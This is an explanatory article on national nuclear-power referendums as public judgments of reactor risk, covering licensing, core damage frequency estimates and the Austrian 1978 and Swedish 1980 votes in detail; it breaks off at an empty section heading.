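# National referendums on nuclear power as public judgments of reactor risk

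## What a referendum decides and what a nuclear regulator decides

In a nuclear referendum, a country's voters vote on whether to build, start, keep or close reactors, or on the laws that permit them. Austria held the first national one in November 1978, over a completed but idle plant at Zwentendorf on the Danube. Switzerland held its first three months later and has voted on the subject many times since. Sweden voted in 1980 and Italy in 1987. An expert authority, the nuclear regulator, also assesses whether each reactor meets safety requirements, and no company may run a reactor without a licence.

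The danger comes mostly from heat, which reactor fuel keeps giving off long after operators stop the chain reaction, so water has to keep flowing past it. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts, and radioactive material may escape through the steel and concrete around it. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 melted part of a reactor core but released little radioactive material. Sweden held its referendum a year later. The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 spread fallout across Europe, and Italy voted eighteen months after it.

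### How a reactor gets its licence

A nuclear plant goes through siting, design, construction, commissioning (testing in which operators load fuel and raise the power), operation and decommissioning. Countries differ in how they license these stages. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Licensing Process for the Construction, Commissioning and Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), a guide for states new to the technology, gives several examples. Britain issues one site licence for the plant's whole lifetime, with 36 standard conditions. Finland grants a construction licence and later an operating licence. India limits its operating licence to five years, after which the operator has to apply again.

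At each step, the applicant must show that the plant is safe. The main document is the safety analysis report, which describes the site, the plant, its behaviour in accidents and the limits within which staff will run it. The applicant submits a preliminary version with the request to build, adds detail as the design settles, and submits a final version with the request to operate. The regulator reviews the report against its own rules and separately verifies the safety assessment. It also sends inspectors to check whether the plant matches its description in the report. If the regulator is satisfied, it grants the licence, usually with conditions. Some of these are hold points, where work stops until the regulator agrees that it can continue.

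Because the procedure is staged, a country can own a finished reactor that nobody may yet start. By then, most of the money has been spent, but the fuel has not been irradiated. Austria held its referendum at this stage.

In some states, according to an IAEA guide, a minister, prime minister or president grants the licence for a nuclear plant, and the regulator supplies information or a recommendation. The guide says this advice matters because senior politicians may lack the technical knowledge to judge whether a plant is safe enough. In other states, the head of the regulator or a commission decides. Under Swiss law, the first permit for a new plant, the general licence, is a political decision on whether the plant may be built at a given site. The public can also have some role in ordinary licensing. In France, an applicant for permission to create a nuclear installation must submit the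 report and results of public hearings.

### How large the risk is, and whether to bear it

Under the IAEA guide, a regulator may license an activity only after confirming that it poses no "undue risk to workers, the public or the environment". Confirming this requires judging both how large the risk is and how much risk would be undue. Evidence and calculation help estimate the size of the risk, even where the evidence is thin, but a society has to choose how much risk it will accept.

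Analysts usually measure the size of a reactor's risk by its core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year of an accident that damages the fuel. Such accidents are too rare for analysts to estimate the frequency from a single plant's record, so they calculate it from chains of smaller failures that could lead to one. Regulators in several countries require this analysis, and Finland requires one assessment before construction and another before operation.

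As a made-up example, suppose a plant loses its outside power supply once in 20 years. It has two backup diesel generators, and each fails to start once in 100 tries. If they fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 tries. Suppose also that in one in five of these blackouts, nobody restores power before the fuel overheats. This chain of failures then has a frequency of 1/20 × 1/10,000 × 1/5, or one in a million per year. Analysts do the same for chains that start with pipe breaks, fires, floods and many other events, then add up the frequencies of all the chains to get the core damage frequency.

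Take a total of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and a country with five reactors that each run for 40 years. That makes 200 reactor-years. The chance that all of them pass without core damage is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 200 times, about 0.980. The chance of at least one accident is the remainder:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^200 ≈ 0.0198, or about 2 percent.

Calculating the risk does not settle whether the country should accept it. One citizen may weigh the 2 percent against the smoke from the coal plants that the reactors would replace and find it acceptable. Another may think of a farming district left uninhabitable for decades and refuse even a tenth of that risk. Both understand the probability correctly, but they disagree about what the electricity is worth, what the alternatives are, and whether people near the plant should carry a risk for the benefit of people far away. A regulator can set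 a ceiling, say 1 in 10,000, and test plants against it, but whoever picks the ceiling has already decided what risk is acceptable. British law sets a different kind of limit by requiring operators to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which makes the answer depend partly on what further safety would cost.

The estimate also depends on judgment. In the invented chain above, the two generators failed independently. If instead one generator failure in ten had a cause that disabled both machines, such as contaminated fuel or a flooded basement, both would fail about once in 1,000 tries, and the whole chain would be about ten times as likely. Engineers have few recorded cases from which to set that "one in ten", so they rely partly on judgment. A large error in the total would matter a great deal. The five reactors have a 0.2 percent chance of an accident over their lifetimes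 if the rate is 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, but an 18 percent chance if it is 1 in 1,000.

The 2 percent figure also assumes that the five reactors' risks are independent. If all five stood on one coast and only a common cause such as an earthquake could damage them, the chance of any accident would fall to about 0.4 percent, but an accident would wreck all five cores at once. The expected number of damaged cores is 0.02 in both cases, and which case is worse is again a matter of preference. Core damage also does not necessarily harm the public, as Three Mile Island showed. To estimate the consequences outside the plant, analysts must also estimate whether the containment would hold, which way the wind would blow and how fast people would leave.

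Estimating a risk and judging whether it is acceptable are not cleanly divided between experts and voters. Regulators make choices about acceptability when they set limits and decide what to count, and voters form their own views of how large the risk is. A person who votes against a reactor may accept the official estimate but dislike the trade-off, or may not believe the estimate, and the ballot paper records the same No. A referendum cannot settle an engineering question. The regulator can still refuse a badly built plant after a Yes vote, and a No vote does not establish that the plant was unsafe.

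### The kinds of referendum

How much a vote settles depends on its legal form, and the four countries used different ones.

Austria's 1978 referendum was a binding vote on an act that parliament had already passed. For ordinary laws, a majority in the National Council, the lower house, can call such a vote, and the act takes effect only if voters approve it (Martinovsky 2012, *Repräsentative Demokratie in Österreich am Beispiel der Volksabstimmung über das Kernkraftwerk Zwentendorf*). Austria also has a consultative referendum, whose result does not legally bind parliament. According to Martinovsky, it has existed at federal level only since 1989, so the government could not have held one nationwide in 1978.

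Sweden's vote was consultative. Parliament calls such a referendum and decides what goes on the ballot, but the result does not legally bind it. Statistiska centralbyrån's *Resultat från folkomröstningen om kärnkraft den 23 mars 1980* (1980), the official count, records that parliament set the date and the three alternatives in a special law in January 1980, about two months before polling day.

Italians vote on nuclear power by abrogative referendum, which can only repeal all or part of an existing law. Under Article 75 of the constitution, 500,000 voters or five regional councils can force a referendum, and a valid Yes vote repeals the provision. One request that came before the Corte costituzionale, Italy's constitutional court, proposed to delete only the words for "the construction and operation of nuclear power plants" from a 1973 law on the state electricity company ENEL. Because voters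 can only remove words from a law, they cannot use this kind of referendum to order a closure or write a safety standard.

Article 75 also sets a quorum, the minimum turnout or number of Yes votes needed for a valid result. In Italy more than half the electorate must take part. An April 1999 vote on electoral law drew 91.5 percent Yes but failed because turnout was 49.6 percent, about 207,000 voters short, according to *Referendum popolari*, the record of results kept by the interior ministry's Dipartimento per gli Affari interni e territoriali. A turnout quorum gives opponents a reason to stay at home, since their No votes help to validate the poll. Silvio Berlusconi, then prime minister, urged Italians not to vote in 2011, according to World Nuclear News' *Italy says no* (2011). The tactic could not have worked on the nuclear question, because the Yes votes alone came to 50.9 percent of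 the electorate. Missing a quorum does not always end the matter. Bulgaria's 2013 nuclear vote fell short of its turnout threshold and bound nobody, but parliament still had to hold a debate, according to Mehr Demokratie, a German campaign for direct democracy.

Swiss citizens can collect signatures to force two kinds of binding vote. A popular initiative is a vote on a constitutional amendment that citizens have drafted. An optional referendum is a vote on an act that parliament has passed, and a majority of No votes stops the act. The Independent's *Swiss vote to keep nuclear power and driving on Sundays*, a news report on the votes of 2003, gives the thresholds as 100,000 signatures for an initiative and 50,000 for a referendum.

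An initiative must also meet a stricter requirement at the vote than an optional referendum. It needs a majority of both voters and cantons, the 26 states of the Swiss federation, six of which have half a vote each. The nuclear initiative of February 1979 lost by 965,927 votes to 920,480 and by 14 cantonal votes to 9, according to Swissvotes, a University of Bern database. Fewer than 23,000 people changing sides would have given it a majority of voters, but it would still have needed three more cantonal votes. An optional referendum needs only a majority of those who vote. The revised Atomic Energy Act passed this way in May 1979, by 982,634 votes to 444,422, according to the Schweizerischer Bundesrat's *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 20. Mai 1979* (1979). Switzerland has no turnout quorum for either instrument, and turnout for the Act was too low to have made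 a referendum valid in Italy.

### The votes in four countries

The meaning of a Yes vote varies across the table. In Austria, it was a vote to start the reactor. In Italy, it was a vote to repeal rules that helped nuclear power, and in the Swiss initiatives, a vote to restrict it. The Swedish percentages include blank ballots in the total. Excluding them raises the share for Line 2, the most popular of the three plans, from 39.1 to 40.5 percent.

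The Swedish and Italian figures are official, and the 1979 Swiss figures come from Swissvotes. Austria's turnout comes from Austria-Forum's encyclopedia entry *Volksabstimmung*. The 2003 figures for the Swiss building stop come from Electoral Geography's *Switzerland. Referendum of May 18 2003*, and the result on closure comes from *Switzerland votes to keep nuclear power* (2003), a notice by the reactor builder Areva. Entries marked "about" are approximate and unofficial. A moratorium is a time-limited stop on building or licensing reactors, and a phase-out is a policy of closing existing ones.

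| Date | Country | Question | Result | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Nov 1978 | Austria | Bring into force the act allowing Zwentendorf to start | Rejected, 49.5% Yes | 64.1% |
| 18 Feb 1979 | Switzerland | Initiative on popular rights and safety at nuclear plants | Rejected, 48.8% Yes | 49.6% |
| 20 May 1979 | Switzerland | Revised Atomic Energy Act | Accepted, 68.9% Yes | 37.6% |
| 23 Mar 1980 | Sweden | Choice among three phase-out plans | Line 1: 18.9%; Line 2: 39.1%; Line 3: 38.7%; blank: 3.3% | 75.6% |
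| 23 Sep 1984 | Switzerland | Initiative against further nuclear plants | Rejected, about 45% Yes | about 42% |
| 8–9 Nov 1987 | Italy | Repeal a rule on siting nuclear plants | Accepted, 80.6% Yes | 65.1% |
| 8–9 Nov 1987 | Italy | Repeal payments to local authorities that host plants | Accepted, 79.7% Yes | 65.1% |
| 8–9 Nov 1987 | Italy | Bar ENEL from nuclear plants abroad | Accepted, 71.9% Yes | 65.1% |
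| 23 Sep 1990 | Switzerland | Initiative for a phase-out | Rejected, about 47% Yes | about 40% |
| 23 Sep 1990 | Switzerland | Initiative for a ten-year building moratorium | Accepted, 54.6% Yes | about 40% |
| 18 May 2003 | Switzerland | Initiative to extend the moratorium | Rejected, 41.6% Yes | 49.6% |
| 18 May 2003 | Switzerland | Initiative to close existing plants | Rejected, 33.8% Yes | about 50% |
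| 12–13 Jun 2011 | Italy | Repeal new rules permitting nuclear generation | Accepted, 94.1% Yes | 54.8% |
| 27 Nov 2016 | Switzerland | Initiative to limit reactors' operating life | Rejected, about 46% Yes | about 45% |
| 21 May 2017 | Switzerland | Energy Act with a ban on new reactors | Accepted, about 58% Yes | about 43% |

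## Austria 1978: the vote on a finished reactor at Zwentendorf

On 5 November 1978, Austrians voted by a margin of about 30,000 not to start their country's only nuclear power plant, which stood complete at Zwentendorf, on the Danube about 35 kilometres west of Vienna. The plant had a boiling-water reactor, in which the fuel boils the cooling water directly and the steam drives a turbine. Its capacity was about 700 megawatts, and it was meant to supply roughly a tenth of Austria's electricity. The final interior ministry figures, which Martinovsky reproduces, are 1,606,777 votes against and 1,576,709 in favour, or 50.47 to 49.53 percent, on a turnout of 64 percent. The totals from election night differ by a few hundred votes.

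### What the ministry had approved and what was still open

In the late 1950s, the electricity company Verbundgesellschaft asked Austria's Geological Survey to assess 29 possible sites. According to Alexander Tollmann, a geology professor who later led one of the main campaigns against the plant, the Survey classed Zwentendorf as "not suitable" in its report of April 1962. Andreas Maurer, the governor of Lower Austria, still lobbied for the plant and won it for his province. Verbundgesellschaft owned half of the operating company and seven provincial utilities owned the rest. In March 1971 the owners decided to build the plant, after Verbundgesellschaft had asked for a two-year delay because of rising costs.

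The federal ministry for health and environmental protection, which licensed the plant, issued 53 partial permits between April 1972 and January 1978, with more than 1,000 conditions on construction and on protecting people and the environment. Accounts differ on whether these permits allowed the plant to operate. The Salzburg anti-nuclear group PLAGE writes in *The unique features about the Austrian people’s No to Zwentendorf NPP* that the plant had every authorisation it needed. Martinovsky agrees, but she also cites Heinz Fischer, then the governing Socialist Party's leader in parliament, who recalled that after the vote he and Chancellor Bruno Kreisky feared the company would go to court to obtain an operating licence. The company would not have needed to do so if it already held one. Most likely the ministry had approved the plant stage by stage but had not yet given final permission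 to operate, and had no obvious legal ground for withholding it.

When the upper house debated the plant in July 1978, the conservative People's Party, then in opposition, objected that there were no regional alarm plans for a reactor accident, no legal rules for transporting fuel rods, and no clear responsibility for reactor safety within the ministry. It also complained that experts at parliamentary hearings had contradicted one another about the radiation dose near the plant. The Socialists had answered similar complaints by saying that Zwentendorf already met these demands. Yet in June they had voted for a new reactor safety commission, which still had to check, before start-up and during operation, that the plant complied with every safety rule.

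Earthquakes had worried critics from the start. In April 1971 the campaigner Walther Soyka warned that the site was seismically dangerous, and he repeated the warning the following year. Engineers can strengthen a plant against earthquakes, but they first have to decide how strong a shock to expect, so the dispute was partly about geology. A parliamentary subcommittee was still questioning seismologists in the spring of 1978, when the building was finished.

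The most obvious unsolved problem was where to put the waste. The operating company had a contract with the French firm COGEMA to reprocess its spent fuel, but France wanted a guarantee that Austria would not block the return of the plutonium and any resulting waste, so Austria needed a site of its own. When the government considered the Waldviertel, a rural region in the north, 3,000 people joined a tractor demonstration there in June 1977, and local mayors turned down generous offers from the chancellor. In January 1978 the mayor of Alberndorf withdrew an offer to take the waste after residents found out. Austria still had no site on polling day.

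### How the experts' disagreement became public

The government tried to settle the argument with an information campaign that ran from October 1976 to June 1977. Officials asked a known critic, the biologist Bernd Lötsch, to draft the questions, then sorted them into ten subjects that included economics, accident risk and the biological effects of radiation. For each subject, a moderator chose a group of scientists that was supposed to include both supporters and opponents of nuclear power. The groups discussed the questions among themselves, appeared at public meetings around the country and wrote up their findings.

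The sociologist Helga Nowotny wrote a companion study for the government, which Martinovsky quotes at length. Organised opponents filled the halls, where the organisers had expected neutral citizens who would listen first and discuss afterwards. In Linz, opponents occupied the podium and the organisers broke off the meeting. In Vienna, on 27 January 1977, some 1,200 people forced their way in, removed the chairman and turned the discussion to how to stop Zwentendorf. The government cancelled the final meeting.

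Nowotny found that balanced panels did not reassure the audience, who treated the critical scientists as allies and the others as enemies. Where a panel lacked critics, people took this as proof that the government had rigged the event. The organisers had also kept politicians and the electricity industry off the platform, so that the facts would come before the decision. To much of the audience, this made the scientists look like a front for politicians who had already decided. Since the plant was nearly finished, the suspicion was reasonable. Nowotny thought the scientists had worked well, and she credited them with trying to separate what they agreed on from what they still disputed. Few people probably noticed this, because journalists gave far more space to banners and scuffles than to the experts' views.

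The share of Austrians who thought nuclear plants more dangerous than other power stations rose from 55 percent in May 1975 to 64 percent after the campaign, in polls that Tollmann cites. He attributed the rise to the campaign, but the polls were about two years apart, and protests had grown a great deal in between. The meetings reached only about 8,000 people directly, so any large effect must have come through the media. The Österreichische Mediathek, Austria's audio and video archive, has traced the change in broadcast coverage. In 1976, reporters described what would happen to the electricity supply without the plant. Within a year they were covering an angry national argument, above all about waste, and by the autumn of 1978 they were covering a fight between parties.

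Parliament then examined the same questions. Its subcommittee met 14 times between February and May 1978, for about 65 hours, and heard 20 experts and 35 representatives of anti-nuclear groups. It released the record of every sitting except one on terrorism. The experts contradicted one another about safety, and each party could cite those who suited it. Opponents also used the hearings to point out missing studies. According to Nuclear Heritage Network's *Anti-nuclear Movement in Austria*, an account by campaigners, one was a study of how radioactivity would spread through the local environment. A voter who followed all this could not easily tell which scientists were right, but could fairly conclude that the risk was less certain than the government had suggested.

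### A law invented for the vote

In *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, Bayer credits anti-nuclear activists and the Socialist youth organisation with proposing a referendum. Chancellor Kreisky resisted the idea until 1978. By then he could no longer count on the People's Party, and he did not want the Socialists to take sole responsibility for a plant that dated from a People's Party government. In Fischer's account, Kreisky was in hospital after an operation when he told his colleagues that he would put the plant to a vote. He thought that a majority would surely support it and that the opposition would have to accept the result.

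Fischer objected that Austria could hold a referendum only on an act of parliament, and that Zwentendorf did not need such an act. Kreisky replied that parliament passed laws for all sorts of nonsense and could surely invent one for this. To provide one, the Socialists presented a draft in June. Its first section required any nuclear plant to have permission in a federal law, on top of the ordinary permits, before it could start. Its second section gave that permission to Zwentendorf.

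Constitutional lawyers in the opposition disliked this procedure. Felix Ermacora, a professor and People's Party member, said the government could decide for itself but was pushing its responsibility onto parliament and then asking citizens to support the manoeuvre. All three parties still voted on 28 June to hold the referendum. The act itself passed with Socialist votes.

Its wording also gave voters an unusually broad decision. The permission was to take account of the economy, energy policy and "technical and health safety", so Austrians were deciding whether they wanted the plant and, at least on paper, whether it was safe. The ballot question, reproduced in Stadtamt Pregarten's *Volksabstimmungen* (2020), named an act "on the peaceful use of nuclear energy in Austria" and mentioned the start-up of the plant only in brackets. Voters could read it as a question about a single reactor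 or about nuclear power altogether.

### The money already spent

In June 1978, the operating company's directors told a parliamentary committee that the plant would have tied up 8.5 billion schillings, including fuel, by the end of the year. Keeping it ready without running it would cost another 32 to 55 million a month. PLAGE recalls "We can't waste all that money!" as the other side's strongest argument. Kreisky had reasoned the same way in hospital, saying the public would not understand throwing billions out of the window.

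The 8.5 billion was a sunk cost, meaning that it could not be recovered whichever way people voted, so by itself it was no reason to start the reactor. The choice should have depended on whether the electricity would be worth more than the remaining costs, including those of waste and of a possible accident. But a finished plant is a better bargain than a planned one. Suppose a plant costs 8 billion to build, its electricity will be worth 6 billion more than it costs to run, and a voter would pay 4 billion to avoid the risk. Before construction, this voter should say No, because the project loses 6 billion overall. Once the plant is built, the same voter should say Yes, because starting it gains 2 billion. Only someone who would pay more than 6 billion to avoid the risk should still refuse. Holding the vote after construction therefore favours the Yes side, even among voters who reason perfectly.

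Supporters also warned that without Zwentendorf there would be blackouts, or that electricity would cost three or four times as much. They had more money too. The state-owned utilities alone spent 30 million schillings on the campaign, according to Nuclear Heritage Network, while the opponents relied on their own savings. But the tabloid *Kronen Zeitung* sided with the opponents, according to *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant*, a page by the House of Austrian History, a museum in Vienna.

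### The reactor or the chancellor?

Shortly before polling day, reporters asked Kreisky whether he would resign if he lost. "I do not want to say that I will definitely not resign," he answered, adding that a defeat would not leave him unaffected. In his memoirs he wrote that he had put himself forward because polling firms told him Socialist voters were not mobilised. He believed the defeat would have been catastrophic if he had not done so.

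Both large parties had backed the plant for years, but the opposition People's Party had meanwhile changed course. hdgö's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant* dates its withdrawal of support to 1977. Bayer puts the decisive break in the summer of 1978, when the party's chairman, Josef Taus, let talks with Kreisky collapse. Taus then united his party behind supporting nuclear power in principle, but only once the safety questions were answered. Much of the party, especially its industrial wing, still wanted the reactor. The party told its supporters to follow their consciences, and Taus was the only leading figure who clearly called for a No.

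When a leader's future depends on a referendum, some voters judge the leader as well as the question on the ballot. People who liked the reactor but wanted Kreisky gone had a reason to vote No, while people who feared the reactor but admired Kreisky had a reason to vote Yes. Either group could also stay at home. Kreisky's hint could therefore have helped or hurt the reactor, depending on how many people were in each group and what they did. The result was less than half a percentage point from a tie, so a small difference between the two groups would have been enough to decide it.

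In July 1979, a research society chaired by Karl Blecha, a leading Socialist who had favoured the plant, published a study of how the parties' supporters had voted. About 13 percent of Socialist supporters had voted No, and only about 9 percent of People's Party supporters had backed the reactor. Many Socialists who opposed nuclear power had stayed at home, while some People's Party supporters who favoured it had voted No out of loyalty. The researchers thought that these effects roughly cancelled out and that the result would have been much the same without the parties' influence.

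PLAGE's *„Kreisky-Effekt“ zugunsten des Nein*, by a veteran of the No campaign, relies mainly on a survey from the summer of 1980. The institute IGF asked 1,500 people how they would vote if the referendum were held again, and 52.5 percent said No. But among those certain to take part, 51.4 percent said Yes. Opposition was strongest among people who might not vote, and IGF described most of the opponents who would stay away as Socialists unwilling to go against their party. PLAGE concludes that Kreisky's hint reduced the No vote in 1978. The survey is too weak to support that conclusion because it measured intentions nearly two years later, and its margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points makes a No share of 52.5 percent compatible with an even split.

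Bayer points to a different group of non-voters, the pro-nuclear supporters of the People's Party. Turnout was low in many districts the party dominated, and he thinks the reactor lost mainly because the party never asked these supporters to go and vote for it. This is compatible with IGF's finding, since many people in both camps could have stayed home.

The local results followed party loyalty in some places but not in others. In Vienna, the working-class district of Simmering voted 67.6 percent Yes, while the prosperous inner city voted 72 percent No. In Vorarlberg, the westernmost province, only 15.6 percent voted Yes, although the Socialists had won 35.6 percent there in the 1975 election. People in Vorarlberg had spent years fighting a planned Swiss reactor at Rüthi, just across the border. The main regional newspaper opposed nuclear power, and even the provincial Socialists had come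 out against Zwentendorf in 1977. Vorarlberg also had the highest turnout in the country.

Calculated from the published percentages, No led by roughly 86,000 votes in Vorarlberg, almost three times its national lead. The rest of Austria as a whole voted Yes. Vorarlberg, which therefore decided the result, was the province where people had argued longest about reactors and where party mattered least. It was also about as far from Zwentendorf as anywhere in Austria. The town of Zwentendorf, which had gained a good deal of money from the construction, voted 55.6 percent Yes.

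Six months later, in May 1979, the Socialists under Kreisky won their best result ever. The referendum is therefore hard to read as a general rejection of the chancellor, although the turnout figures do not show whether the same people voted both times. Pelinka's *The nuclear power referendum in Austria* (1983) describes the campaign as an indirect confrontation between government and opposition, in which the trade unions and employers' associations sided with the government and lost. Pelinka took the result as a sign that the political elite could no longer manage a controversial issue and that voters had become less predictable. Bayer disagrees about the voters, since 92.9 percent of them chose one of the two large parties in 1979. Gehmacher and Plasser's *The Austrian nuclear power referendum and its influence* (1980), a paper for the research firm GfK, uses survey data to study how the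 reactor issue affected the 1979 election, and also discusses the problems of polling on such a question. Polls before the referendum had pointed to a clear Yes, and the result surprised nearly everyone.

The evidence suggests that party allegiance strongly influenced the vote. It does not show that Kreisky's hint changed the outcome, or even which way it swayed voters.

### From a narrow No to a ban

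The referendum did not itself prohibit anything. Voters had rejected the whole act, including the section that required special permission for a nuclear plant. The law therefore remained unchanged, and the company needed only the ordinary permits. Two writers on the referendum, Neisser and Windhager, had pointed out before the vote that a No would not automatically stop the reactor.

Voters rejected the Zwentendorf reactor by less than one percentage point. On election night, Kreisky told Fischer that a narrow No was better than a narrow Yes, which would have choked the party until the next election. He offered to resign, but the party leadership refused and gave him wider powers. To prevent a lawsuit over the operating licence, the government then had a very short bill drafted that banned building or starting any plant in Austria that produces energy from nuclear fission. Parliament passed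 it unanimously on 15 December 1978, within six weeks of the vote.

Many politicians considered the matter unsettled. Both large parties said that the ban could be lifted, but only by a second referendum. In 1980 the trade unions led a petition to parliament for nuclear power, which drew more signatures than a rival petition against it. Opinion polls moved in favour of starting the reactor. The company's owners, who were still paying to maintain the plant, sued the state in 1981 for 7.2 billion schillings in compensation, and a district court rejected the claim.

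The last serious attempt came under Kreisky's successor, Fred Sinowatz. He hoped the two large parties would agree on a new referendum, for which the condition was a two-thirds majority in parliament. Bayer concludes from the parliamentary record that an agreement was quite possible, but that the plant's supporters within the People's Party could not win over their colleagues. On 21 March 1985, the motion received 91 votes to 90, far short of two thirds. The People's Party voted against it as a bloc, along with one Socialist and most of the Freedom Party, the Socialists' coalition partner.

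That same month, the owners agreed to wind up the company quietly. They sold the fuel rods and other parts, and many of the trained staff went to work at German nuclear plants. The total cost had reached 14 billion schillings, about 1 billion euros. Part of the increase since 1978 came from keeping a restart possible. At the monthly rates the directors had quoted before the vote, more than six years of maintenance would have cost between 2.4 and 4.2 billion schillings.

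The Chernobyl accident happened in April 1986. Within days of learning its scale, Sinowatz, both main candidates for president and the mayor of Vienna declared the Zwentendorf project permanently over. Since then, 85 to 90 percent of Austrians have opposed nuclear power, according to PLAGE.

Bayer argues that Austria's political parties built the anti-nuclear consensus themselves, largely after 1985. He writes that the protest movement put the reactor on the political agenda but faded after the referendum and had no visible influence on the later debates. Campaigners, by contrast, say that citizens taught their politicians a lesson. In a later thesis, Bayer adds that this popular account leaves out how enthusiastic Austria once was about nuclear power. Müller, in *Austria*, also treats the parties as the main actors, but argues that they changed position in response to public opinion, trading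 policy for votes or office.

The events of 1985 fit Bayer's account better, because public opinion then favoured the reactor and party rivalry still blocked it. But he relies mostly on parliamentary records, which focus on politicians, and his argument tends to understate a lasting effect of the referendum. The vote persuaded every party that only another vote could reverse the decision, which kept the reactor idle until Chernobyl. This delay gave Austria time to become an anti-nuclear country, which the 1978 result had not made it.

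Parliament gave the ban constitutional rank in 1999, and it remains in force in 2026. Austria also opposes nuclear power in its foreign policy. Zimakov (2019), in *Opposition to Nuclear Power as a Driver of Austrian State Policy*, writes that it puts pressure on neighbouring countries with reactors, ultimately aims for a nuclear phase-out across the European Union, and refuses to buy electricity from foreign nuclear plants. Brussels Signal's *Against nuclear power* (2026), an opinion piece by an Austrian who supports the technology, calls the country's position absurd because it imports nuclear electricity anyway. Both descriptions can be true, because a country can refuse contracts and certificates for nuclear power but cannot separate out the current from a French or Czech reactor once it has entered a shared grid.

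## Sweden 1980: a choice among three phase-out plans

On 23 March 1980, sixteen months after the Austrian vote, Swedes chose among three plans for giving up nuclear power, called Lines 1, 2 and 3. Sweden had six reactors running and six more finished or under construction. Under Lines 1 and 2, all twelve would run for an unstated number of years and then close. Under Line 3, the six in use would close within ten years and the others would never start. Line 2 won the most votes, barely ahead of Line 3. The referendum was advisory, so parliament decided how to act on the result. It set a closing date of 2010, later abandoned that date, and in 2010 repealed the phase-out.

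### How Three Mile Island led to a vote

In 1970 and 1971 every party in parliament supported a plan for eleven reactors, and hardly anyone outside the industry paid attention, as Holmberg and Hedberg recount in the University of Gothenburg collection *Energy Opinion Compared Across Time and Space* (2013). The Centre Party, formerly the farmers' party, broke the agreement in 1973. *Saving Swedish Energy Policy* (Lofstedt 1992) traces the change to the party's energy expert, Birgitta Hambraeus, who had raised the dangers of nuclear waste the previous autumn, partly to attract urban middle-class voters. The Communists also turned against reactors, while the Social Democrats, Liberals and Conservatives remained in favour, so the dispute cut across the usual division between left and right.

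Thorbjörn Fälldin, the Centre Party's leader, promised in the 1976 election to start no new reactors and to close the existing ones by 1985. The Social Democrats lost power for the first time in 44 years, partly because of this issue. But Fälldin governed with the Liberals and Conservatives, who soon made him allow a finished reactor to start. The coalition collapsed in October 1978. According to the Swedish Government's *Sweden's first national report under the Convention of Nuclear Safety* (1998), the parties had disagreed about whether to hold a referendum on nuclear power and whether to permit another reactor at Forsmark, north of Stockholm.

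A Liberal minority government took over and proposed a programme of twelve reactors. On 27 March 1979, the board of the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate approved loading fuel into two that were finished. The accident at Three Mile Island began the next day.

Olof Palme, the leader of the Social Democrats, had long supported nuclear power and opposed a referendum. On 4 April, after a week of intense news coverage, he announced that he wanted one. Lofstedt attributes this change to the election due in September, in which Palme feared losing more anti-nuclear voters to the Centre Party. The other parties agreed within hours. In May the government presented a law that kept all new reactors shut until after the vote, including the two that the regulator had just approved.

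The Three Mile Island accident led Sweden to hold a referendum, but it made Swedes more hostile to nuclear power for only a few months. Holmberg and Hedberg estimate that negative attitudes rose by 5 to 10 percentage points. The increase was largest among Social Democratic supporters, perhaps partly because many people took Palme's announcement as a move against nuclear power. By the September election, six months before the referendum, opinion had returned to a roughly even split. Postponing the referendum until March had kept the question out of that election, but the Social Democrats still lost narrowly, and Fälldin became prime minister again.

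### What was on the three ballot papers

Lines 1 and 2 shared their main text, parts of which appear in Vattenfall's *Opposition to nuclear power*, a history by the state power company. Sweden would close its reactors "as fast as possible", so long as it had enough electricity to protect jobs and welfare, and would build none beyond the twelve. Folkkampanjen's *The Referendum*, an account by the anti-nuclear campaign that supported Line 3, translates the same phrase as "at the speed possible", which sounds much less urgent. Neither line set a date, as the timing would depend on jobs and the supply of electricity. Safety would determine the order in which the reactors closed, according to WordDisk's *1980 Swedish nuclear power referendum*, an encyclopedia entry.

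Line 2 had additional clauses calling for state or municipal ownership of nuclear plants and other major energy facilities. It also called for the country to save energy, invest in renewable sources and prevent direct electric heating in new permanent buildings. The Christian Science Monitor editorial *Sweden's vote for -- and against -- nuclear power* also mentions oversight of the plants by local citizens. The Conservatives backed Line 1, while the Social Democrats and Liberals backed Line 2. The choice between these two lines was mainly about public ownership and energy saving, since both allowed the same twelve reactors.

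The Centre Party, the Communists and the small Christian Democratic party supported Line 3. It would stop nuclear expansion at once, close the six operating reactors within ten years, ban uranium mining and put more effort into conservation and alternative energy. Abrahamson and Johansson's *Summary of the Swedish nuclear power referendum* (1980) lists four of the other six reactors as complete and awaiting fuel, and two as still under construction. Austria's referendum had concerned leaving one finished reactor idle, whereas Line 3 meant abandoning four, along with two partly built ones, and retiring six working reactors early.

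### Two majorities in one result

With 3.3 percent of ballots blank, the shares of the three lines add up in two ways:

- For completing and using twelve reactors (Lines 1 and 2): 18.9 + 39.1 = 58.0 percent.
- For some form of phase-out (all three lines): 18.9 + 39.1 + 38.7 = 96.7 percent.

Both sums are correct, but the one for completing the twelve reactors is more informative, because people could vote against completion, and 38.7 percent did. All three plans were for a phase-out, so people could only withhold their support for one by leaving the ballot blank or staying at home. Without the blank ballots, 60 percent voted for completing the reactors and 100 percent for a phase-out, but the second figure would have been 100 percent whatever voters thought of nuclear power.

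Folkkampanjen combines the votes for Lines 2 and 3, 77.8 percent of the total, to argue that parliament should have restricted electric heating. No line won a majority, and Line 2 led Line 3 by 0.4 percentage points, or roughly 20,000 of the 4.7 million ballots. If the plan with the most votes had automatically won, a small shift toward Line 3 would have made it the winner, although 58 percent of voters had chosen to complete the reactors it would have scrapped.

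The CIA's *Sweden* (1980), a memorandum written for the US Treasury twelve days after the vote, described a wide margin, 58 percent to 39, for expanding nuclear power. Time's *A key vote on energy policy heartens pronuke forces in Europe* also counted a clear majority for the pro-nuclear side. Abrahamson and Johansson replied in July that such reports were wrong, because Sweden would build no further plants and would have none in operation within about 25 years.

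The CIA memorandum was more accurate about the next five years, in which all six waiting reactors started. Abrahamson and Johansson were closer to the text of the ballot, although it did not mention their 25-year period. They were also right that the result ended plans for a larger nuclear program, since the utilities had once planned about three times the capacity that the first eleven reactors would provide. But their forecast depended on parliaments staying committed to the phase-out for 25 years, and most people who voted for a phase-out had chosen the lines that postponed it.

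### Why no option offered permanent nuclear power

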